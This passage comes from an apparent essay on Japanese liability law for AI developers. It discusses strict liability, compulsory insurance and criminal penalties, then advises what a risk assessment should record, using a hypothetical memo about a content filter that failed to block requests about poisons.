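Another difficulty is that a small developer could not pay the ¥500 billion that 5,000 deaths would cost at the same invented value per life. A company that would already be bankrupted by a smaller disaster has little reason to prevent a larger one. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to see the risk assessments before setting a premium. However, insurers cannot easily price a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so the study group expected the state to cover part of the risk.

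Strict liability also leaves the criminal law unchanged. A company might want its staff to find every fault, but a manager who found one could still be prosecuted for failing to repair it. Inatani argued in a written opinion of January 2024 that Japan should reform regulation, civil liability and criminal penalties together, so that companies have a reason to supply the information regulators need. He is right that the reforms depend on one another. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for faults, and graded penalties give it a reason to report them, but neither will persuade engineers to cooperate if they expect to be prosecuted themselves.

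### What the author of a risk assessment should record

None of these reforms is in force in Japan, so an author has to write under the present law. The courts' reasoning suggests recording four things: the evidence for the danger, how uncertain it is, the precaution chosen and the reason for choosing it. In Case B, the manager might have written this on 1 March:

> On 24 February we sent 40 requests about poisons through the old interface, and the filter blocked none of them. We tested one model and have not checked the others. We have searched 30 of our 90 days of logs and found no misuse. The head of safeguards is responsible for the repair, which will take until 15 March. Today we are closing the interface to everyone except six hospitals, which use it to check drug doses, and we will read their traffic every day. If we find any misuse, we will close the interface completely.

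This is far more specific than a sentence about imperfect safeguards. It would be damaging if nobody then did what it describes, but if the staff did, it would be the best evidence that they had been careful. It shows why they did not close the whole interface, a decision that might otherwise look reckless after a death. The colleague who has to repair the filter can also learn from it what is wrong.

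An author should separate what the company has measured from what it predicts. A court would have little reason to doubt a fact about the company's own system, such as "The filter blocked none of 40 requests." "An untrained person could probably follow the answers" is a judgement, so the author should give the grounds for it and say who disagreed. The forecast in the TEPCO case carried less weight because its publisher had hardly explained it. The author should also say which harm a rating such as "low" covers.

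The assessment must also reach someone who can act on it. If publishing the details would help a poisoner, the company can withhold them until the repair is finished, but it should immediately tell the responsible managers and any customers who need to protect themselves. The author should then keep the record up to date, adding the reason for any delay in the repair and the extra precautions taken in the meantime. Once the repair is finished, the author should add the completion date and the result of a new test.
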